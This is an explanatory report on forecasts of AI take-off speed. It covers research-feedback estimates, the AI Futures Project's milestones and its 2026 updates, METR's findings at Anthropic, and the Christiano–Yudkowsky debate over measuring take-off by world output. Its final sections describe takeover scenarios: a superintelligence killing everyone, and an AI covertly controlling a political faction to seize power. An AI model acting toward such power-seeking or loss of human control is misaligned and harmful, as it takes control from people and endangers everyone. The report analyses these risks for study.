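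The best available estimates put r a little above 1, with wide margins. GovAI cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, though the 90 per cent intervals for two of the areas extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in an area as a crude stand-in for research labour. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to software may have come from hardware, which would make their estimates too high. On the other hand, most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

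GovAI averages the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, which is too late for Nim's market. In the first six months, software efficiency would double about 1.4 times, compared with 1.3 times without acceleration.

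A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although GovAI itself warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. The tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and r stayed the same.

### Faster copies or better ones

Using a single r implies that a thousand mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

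An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone would leave the laboratory with a vast AI workforce held up until people finish the tasks that AI cannot do, while capability gains alone would spread the same limited workforce over more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

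Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, based on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the overall share a great deal.

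Tadepalli's 49 per cent is the chance of any acceleration that sustains itself, including one too gradual to count as a fast take-off. At the central estimate of 1.07, a doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only 5 per cent, so making progress ten times as fast would take 47 such doublings.

### Years of progress in one year

GovAI's 17 months also start from today's pace, and full automation would presumably make research faster straight away. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, include this initial jump. Their model begins when AI can do all AI research, holds computing power fixed and has three uncertain quantities:

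- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve only so far before it reaches its limits, and the distance to those limits is uncertain.

They drew random values for all three many times and recorded how much progress followed. From the results, they estimated a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would take less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A "year of progress" here means what AI has recently gained in a year from better software and more computing power combined, so software alone would have to match the gains from both.

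Over a period as short as six months, the initial speed-up can matter more than r. If software progress became eight times as fast and r were exactly 1, six months would bring four years' worth of software progress without any further acceleration. If GovAI's calculation began at eight times today's pace, the next tenfold acceleration would take about two months instead of 17. A fast take-off is therefore possible without a software intelligence explosion, and an explosion with a small initial speed-up could be too slow to count as a fast take-off.

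Like the surveys' two-year answers, these one-year results give only an upper limit on the probability for six months. For ten years of progress, that limit is 20 per cent. Halving it would be wrong, because the progress may have taken only a few months in some of the simulations that passed the one-year test.

Even a precise six-month figure would not answer Nim's question, because nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress separate an AGI from a superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden's estimate implies a 60 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of full automation if the gap is three years, and a 20 per cent chance if it is ten. Experts might also recognise an AGI before AI can do all AI research, in which case some of the six months would pass before the feedback loop was fully running.

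The limits of software are the most speculative part. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. In a reply to a critic, Davidson agreed that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very large explosions. James Tillman, who works with Davidson at the research organisation Forethought, questions one high estimate in its podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The estimate comes from a calculation in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years.

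### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Twenty million of them might produce excellent proposals and then have to wait for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats running experiments, running the AI researchers and training new models as separate uses of computing power, and there could be too little for any of them. Tadepalli's model covers only running the AI researchers, so it can't be used to answer the objection.

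The shortage would be less serious if thought could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of the two changed as the price of computing fell relative to wages. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how much research even an unlimited workforce can do.

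Two models gave opposite answers. The first counts raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, which means researchers can replace chips fairly easily. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and gives σ of about zero, which means researchers can hardly replace chips. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, but the largest AI models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

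If the second model is right, a software explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion on their own. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because although each experiment would need less compute, the models that the experiments are supposed to represent would also grow in effective size.

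The data cannot show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if it did. GovAI wants companies to report how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would allow a much better test.

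AI researchers could reduce their need for computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, finding improvements that need no experiments, or learning more from small ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change whether an explosion can sustain itself. Over six months, though, a single thousandfold gain could make an enormous difference, even if progress slowed afterwards.

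Small tests can also mislead. Davidson and Tillman discuss the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model at a time. Both are beneficial only at large scale. An AI researcher with a small budget might have tried them, seen little improvement and abandoned them.

Training time is a further constraint. According to GovAI, the largest training runs can take three months or more, so only about two consecutive runs would fit into Nim's window. A laboratory could instead keep improving a model it had already trained, or find ways to reach the same ability with less training. GovAI says it is unclear how far either approach could go.

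### Erdil's case for a slower course

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the better-known sceptics of the software-only route. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose model of take-off gives much faster results. Erdil described a software-only singularity as a loop in which AI gets so much better at using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data that, for example, ten years of progress take six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to be highly confident in this, and gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

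Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is late by current standards, but in April 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. Patel has moved further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks it will then produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the top experts in every field by 2030.

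Kokotajlo's reply to Erdil in Patel's debate was mainly about how soon the software feedback loop will start. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects current weaknesses, such as how much data models need, to disappear fairly quickly once it does. That would weaken Erdil's point about fixed data but not the objection about chips, because chips would be just as scarce relative to the new workforce.

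Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent includes futures in which nobody automates AI research within three years and the loop never starts, so it is also not the chance of a fast take-off once AGI exists. If, to use an invented figure, Erdil thought there was a 40 per cent chance of automating AI research in that time, his answer would imply a 25 to 50 per cent chance of a software-only singularity given automation. He could then expect AGI much later than Kokotajlo does and still think a fast take-off was quite likely to follow.

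## From automated coder to superintelligence: the AI Futures Project's forecasts

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over the coding at a fictional American company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. Robots that build more robots follow in 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the main writers, goes through the plot in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview. The group has since built a more detailed model of take-off and revised its forecasts several times, most sharply in November 2026.

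### Milestones instead of AGI

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term AGI, because people define it so differently, and forecasts a series of more precise milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test used in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace all the human coders of an AI company | Matches the company's human coders working without AI, using 5% of its computing power |
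| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, making human researchers unnecessary | Also chooses and interprets experiments as well as if every researcher were as good as the best one, using 1% of the computing power |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
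| Superintelligence (ASI) | Do virtually all cognitive tasks much better than the best humans | Could automate the same share of jobs at a level far above the best humans |

The limits on computing power matter because an AI coder that needed all of a company's chips would leave none for experiments.

"Far above the best humans" has a numerical definition. The gap between an ASI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If s is ability in standard deviations, then:

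s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

If the best human at a task is four standard deviations above the median professional, an ASI would have to be twelve above. Nobody alive could be that good, so the project imagines drawing people from an unlimited number of parallel Earths. This gives the model an exact threshold for ASI, but a prediction market could hardly use it, because nobody can rank a real AI against imaginary people.

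### Which milestones match "AGI to ASI"?

The step from TED-AI to ASI best matches "AGI to superintelligence", because TED-AI is general by definition, whereas an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher might be very bad at law or medicine. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI on its charts.

But the probabilities that the project published in December 2025 cover the transition from AC to ASI, and neither that post nor the August 2026 update gives one for TED-AI to ASI. The August update charts when each author expects TED-AI and ASI, but readers cannot work out the chance of a short gap between them from separate dates.

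The AC figures still provide a lower limit. AI that can do nearly every remote job can almost certainly do a coder's, so TED-AI should arrive no earlier than AC, and the step from TED-AI to ASI is only part of the longer interval. For any length of time t:

P(TED-AI to ASI within t) ≥ P(AC to ASI within t)

Suppose an AC arrives in January, a TED-AI in September and an ASI the following January. The project would record a twelve-month take-off. On Manifold, if experts regarded the TED-AI as the first AGI, the take-off would have lasted four months, which meets Nim's definition of fast.

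Experts may well accept something weaker as AGI. If they eventually chose GPT-6 Astra, for instance, AGI would have arrived before any AC existed, and even the interval from AC to ASI would understate the time from AGI to ASI.

### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

The model has three stages, the first of which ends when an automated coder (AC) arrives. The model originally forecast that arrival by extrapolating from METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In August 2026, the project added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up human coders.

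Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, illustrate the last method with Kokotajlo's estimates. He estimates that AI made coders twice as fast in August 2026 and that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. A speed-up of one means no help, so they subtract one from each figure and assume the remainder doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an AC arrival date of May 2028.

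The second stage, from AC to SAR, depends on research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. An AC can code an experiment very quickly, but the experiment may still have to wait for chips. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so the same chips produce more progress. The authors estimated in August that the best human researcher at an AI company gets about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher does.

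The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the automated coder's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. There is some evidence that AI's taste is already good. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, suggest that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on research problems whose answers can be checked.

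In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, an ASI follows the SAR within months, while in others progress stalls and the company needs more chips before it can reach ASI.

This approach differs from Davidson and Houlden's, which relies mainly on trends in how efficiently software uses computing power. The AI Futures Project also lets the company acquire more chips during take-off instead of holding the supply fixed.

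### The forecasts of December 2025

Lifland ran the model with his own parameters and then adjusted the results for things it leaves out:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The larger adjustment is to the three-year forecast, because the model does not include AI designing better chips, building more of them or automating the wider economy. Lifland thinks these would often produce an ASI within three years even if software improvements were not enough. They matter less within one year because they take longer to have an effect. He also thinks a company with many AI researchers would shift towards research that needs fewer experiments.

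The chance of going from AC to ASI within six months can be no higher than the one-year figures of 26 or 30 per cent. A log-normal curve through each pair of figures, as in the earlier estimates for Metaculus, gives a six-month chance of about 17 per cent for the model and 15 per cent for Lifland. Lifland's curve has a median of 2.1 years, close to the two years he gave separately in February 2026, so it summarises his view reasonably well at longer intervals. It could easily be wrong at six months.

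If 15 per cent is about right, his probability of getting from TED-AI to ASI within six months should be at least that high. It might be much higher, because AI will probably have taken over AI research by the time TED-AI exists.

Kokotajlo expected a faster take-off than Lifland, with a median of about a year from full coding automation to superintelligence. But he trusted the model less on the speed of take-off than on when take-off would begin, and he didn't trust it very much on that either.

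### Five doublings

The speed of take-off depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last. The next four then take 1.4, 0.98, 0.69 and 0.48 months, so after about five and a half months research is 32 times as fast as at the start.

If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the next four take 2.4, 2.9, 3.5 and 4.1 months, and reaching the same speed takes almost 15 months. Research still becomes much faster, but the speed-up takes longer than Nim's six months.

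In the AI Futures Project's model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median run of its newer model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if improvements in taste are the only source of progress. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The project based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range at other skills.

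The ratio varies widely between runs. Successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of runs, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

The 38 per cent is not the chance of a fast take-off. If the first doubling took four months instead of two, five doublings would take 11 months even with a ratio of 0.7. But the ratio leaves out the extra chips and better coding that the full model includes, so a run with a ratio slightly above 1 can still reach an ASI fairly quickly. The extra chips also make very slow take-offs less common than in the *AI 2027* model.

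In this model, early take-offs tend to be fast. Of the runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a ratio below that of *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all runs. This is partly because the project assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly in taste. Kokotajlo was not sure that early take-offs would be faster. He thought a late one might be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

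### Slower take-off, earlier start

Between January and August 2026, the authors' median dates for an AC moved much closer:

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

AI agents had improved at coding faster than the authors expected. The August forecasts were still very uncertain, especially at the late end. Halstead, who made his first forecast that month, gave a 10 per cent chance that an AC would arrive after January 2050.

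Over the same period, the project came to forecast a slower take-off. Earlier versions of the model applied each software improvement immediately, but a company often has to train a new AI system before it benefits from one. The August version simulates this training, which lowers the forecast chance of a very fast take-off.

Halstead made two further changes to his own forecast for the step from AC to TED-AI. In a randomly chosen quarter of runs, he set a minimum length of six months, in case research involves sequential steps that the model does not capture. To allow for AI making more chips, he also gave each run a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, each equally likely.

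His six-month minimum applies to an earlier stretch of progress than Nim's six-month limit. A run could take eight months to go from AC to TED-AI and three more to reach an ASI. If experts waited for TED-AI before declaring AGI, those last three months would fall within Nim's limit. In the other three-quarters of runs, even AC to TED-AI can take less than six months.

The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not account for a government ordering a stop or companies choosing to slow down. The project's earlier supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none.

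### November: a research breakthrough expected in 2027

In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave a SAR only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

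Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. From this, they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had put the chance of so large an effect by November at no more than 4 per cent in any of their August forecasts.

They used several methods to work out when a SAR would arrive:

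| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
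| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of the methods rely on data from the same company, so their similar dates are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The February date is also fragile, because it comes from fewer than one in 25 runs and so depends on unusual combinations of parameters. When the authors also required AI's effect to have been 1.2-fold in May, the model gave a later date.

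If a software-only singularity occurs, Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence about a year away. Counting from November 2026, that means late 2027. If a SAR arrived in May 2027, the ASI would follow only about six months later, presumably with TED-AI in between. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the singularity will happen at all.

The November forecasts also imply a quick step from SAR to TED-AI. If the SAR appears in September 2027, TED-AI would have to follow in less than four months to arrive before 2028. But the headline forecasts stop at TED-AI, so they mainly change the estimated chance of an early AGI, not the chance that an ASI follows within six months. The model links early take-offs to fast ones, which gives some reason to raise the estimate for ASI too, but Kokotajlo had already doubted that link.

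### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

Scores on the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated overall that the rate had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

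When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4-fold. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and Astra's results show how far ability at such tasks can exceed ability at vaguer ones.

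METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7. The guess is very uncertain, and other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, even to people who had seen it.

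METR, which had more freedom to state its conclusions, found it plausible in a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

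Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If software alone is responsible for the doubling, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
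2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips is unchanged, the gain from labour must be the square of this figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner. To sustain the new pace, AI may now have to be speeding up researchers about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated a twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the second step depends on a simple assumption about how labour and computing power combine. If the acceleration causes further acceleration, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

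### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

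The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term loosely to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

These statements can both be true. If research is getting harder, a laboratory might need increasing help from AI to keep progress steady. Google DeepMind may also have automated less of its research than Anthropic, or measured progress differently. Either way, the October report is a good reason not to apply METR's estimate to the whole industry. But a fast take-off would need only one company to succeed, so steady progress at Google would not prevent a take-off at Anthropic.

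### The project's misses and its critics

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Its model for *AI 2027* did not properly account for software improvements becoming harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the speed-up before AI could fully automate coding. Correcting these and other problems delayed the median date for full coding automation by three to five years. Less than a year later, the project concluded that the corrected model had greatly underestimated the speed-up.

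Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admitted that a graph published with *AI 2027* had shown the wrong curve for the length of coding tasks.

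If events moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, its one-year take-off would last about a year and a half. In February, AI's effect on research speed was one of the measures lagging behind the scenario. By November, after METR's report, the project thought this effect was five months ahead of the scenario.

The title *AI 2027* was not a firm prediction, although some critics treated it as one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at publication that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. The writers kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland told AXRP that the take-off forecast helped to space out the milestones but otherwise mainly explained the writers' reasoning. The scenario therefore adds little independent support to the forecast.

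The newer model is more careful, but only some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its account of what happens after full automation is especially hard to test because no company has reached that stage. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about take-off speed to emerge in the following year and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than the value of any parameter.

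The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the project may have overcorrected in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report when AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He still expects TED-AI or an ASI to follow quickly once a SAR exists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

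AI agents have done much worse when asked to complete a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye compared the models with only one technique, so the result could be unrepresentative. But a SAR would have to make such discoveries routinely, and the gap is large given that the AI Futures Project expects a SAR within about a year.

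Another objection is that, after a SAR arrives, a company could run millions of AI researchers but would still have to divide a problem between them, coordinate their work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* says that models of an intelligence explosion lack a parameter for the limits on doing this. If one discovery has to precede the next, a larger workforce cannot work on both at once. Halstead's six-month minimum is a rough allowance for such delays, but he applied it to only a quarter of his runs and only as far as TED-AI.

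## Growth in world output as a measure of take-off

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano proposed measuring take-off by the growth of the world economy, whereas the AI Futures Project measures it by what AI can do. He called take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it. He chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

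### Four-year and one-year doublings

If output doubles in n years, its average annual growth rate is:

g = 2^(1/n) − 1

A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. At an ordinary 3 per cent, a doubling takes about 23 years. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any four years that contained the one-year doubling would count as a four-year doubling, and hardly any take-off would count as fast.

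These invented paths show how the definition works when growth is rising:

| Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Output multiplied by | Take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% | 2.6 | Slow |
| 3%, 4%, 6%, 15% | 1.3 | Fast |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 84% | 2.0 | Slow |

The last path counts as slow by Christiano's definition, although the economy takes about two years to go from ordinary growth to doubling every year. He once compared a slow take-off to the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast.

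Economists could apply the definition without dating AGI or superintelligence, and without agreeing on what either term means or whether AI caused the growth. They would need good figures for world output, which are hard to produce when prices and products change quickly. They might also have to wait a long time, because they could not classify a take-off until output had doubled within four years or within one.

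A recovery from a war or depression could look like a take-off. Kokotajlo searched the historical record for doublings of world output that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long, and found a near miss. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before that. It had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

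### Why Christiano expected gradual growth

Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much effect on the world. Before any AI could make output grow by 100 per cent in a year, a weaker one should make it grow by perhaps 50 per cent. He expected years to pass between the two. Investors have a reason to fund the weaker AI first. If a company could raise some sum to build an AI able to take over the world, somebody could have profited by raising half as much six months earlier to build one that merely transformed it.

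He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees as the best argument against his view. If the last AI before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and growth would come suddenly. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or run an economy, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

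The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still hardly affect output until just before it became transformative, because it starts as such a small part of the economy. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people:

total output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output grows by 3 per cent a year and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces about as much as people do. Total output has grown 2.2-fold over the preceding four years, so take-off is slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces a third as much as people. Total output has then grown only 1.5-fold over the preceding four years, so take-off is fast. Take-off changes from slow to fast when AI output grows slightly more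 than threefold a year.

Christiano believed AI's output was already growing faster than that, but he expected several things to slow take-off down. People and AI working together should produce more than the two would separately, which makes AI valuable earlier. Chips and other capital would grow more slowly than AI labour. Investment in AI could not keep rising so quickly once it reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. But companies might use a large share of their AI systems for AI research, which would accelerate progress while AI labour was still equivalent to millions of people rather than billions.

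When he wrote the 2018 essay, he gave a fast take-off a 30 per cent chance, which he raised to between 40 and 50 per cent in his reply to the forum post. Most of that probability was for paths close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10 per cent to the sudden leaps that other writers feared. Defining take-off by output is meant to avoid arguments about AGI, but he thought that some ways of measuring output would show a fast take-off and others a slow one, mainly because it is unclear how much AI research is worth compared with other mental work.

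### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued about it on Discord. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that Christiano was a gradualist only compared with Yudkowsky, since he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast take-off.

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone. He accepted that weaker systems would come first, but denied that they would be worth nearly as much or that the economy would absorb them in time.

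Much of his case rested on regulation and slow adoption. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time, because testing and approval take up the rest. Perfect machine translation would not remove legal barriers to trade and migration. Governments that wanted to double output could already open their borders and allow more housing, he argued, but they choose not to, and they could also stop AI from building houses.

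Yudkowsky also argued that small improvements can have sudden effects. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit if it leads to 1.001. An AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10 per cent of the effect on the world. Although evolution was not aiming at usefulness, he thought human history showed that a modest change in design can bring many abilities at once, and that AI researchers might find such a change too.

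Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore expect different growth figures from the same series of steadily improving AI systems. Christiano's forecast required the second-best system to be very valuable and companies to adopt it quickly, while Yudkowsky's required only one of these conditions to fail.

So far, AI has not brought growth anywhere near 19 per cent. In October, Messer (2026) wrote in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the AI boom did not appear in productivity data, and would not until companies stopped cutting costs and started building. AI generated a large amount of mathematics that same month. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that very impressive AI could have almost no effect on output. Christiano's view has held up better on the technology itself, which has advanced through many intermediate systems. His prediction about output could still come true, since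 world output has not yet doubled in a single year.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect the gap between AI's abilities and economic output to last. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. They write that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags". Some people in the industry expect much faster growth, including Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

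At 4 to 5 per cent annual growth, world output takes 14 to 18 years to double. If Moll and Imas are right, a superintelligence could exist for a decade without the take-off qualifying as either fast or slow under Christiano's definition.

### Losing control before growth rises

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to measuring take-off by world output at all. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and loss of control both result from AI's abilities, but they may require different abilities and take different lengths of time. He saw no good reason to expect them to happen together, and saw several ways people could lose control before growth sped up.

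One of them concerns cost. To automate much of the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might still be clever enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. Seizing power can also be quicker than rebuilding industry. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, less time than many companies need to plan and build a factory.

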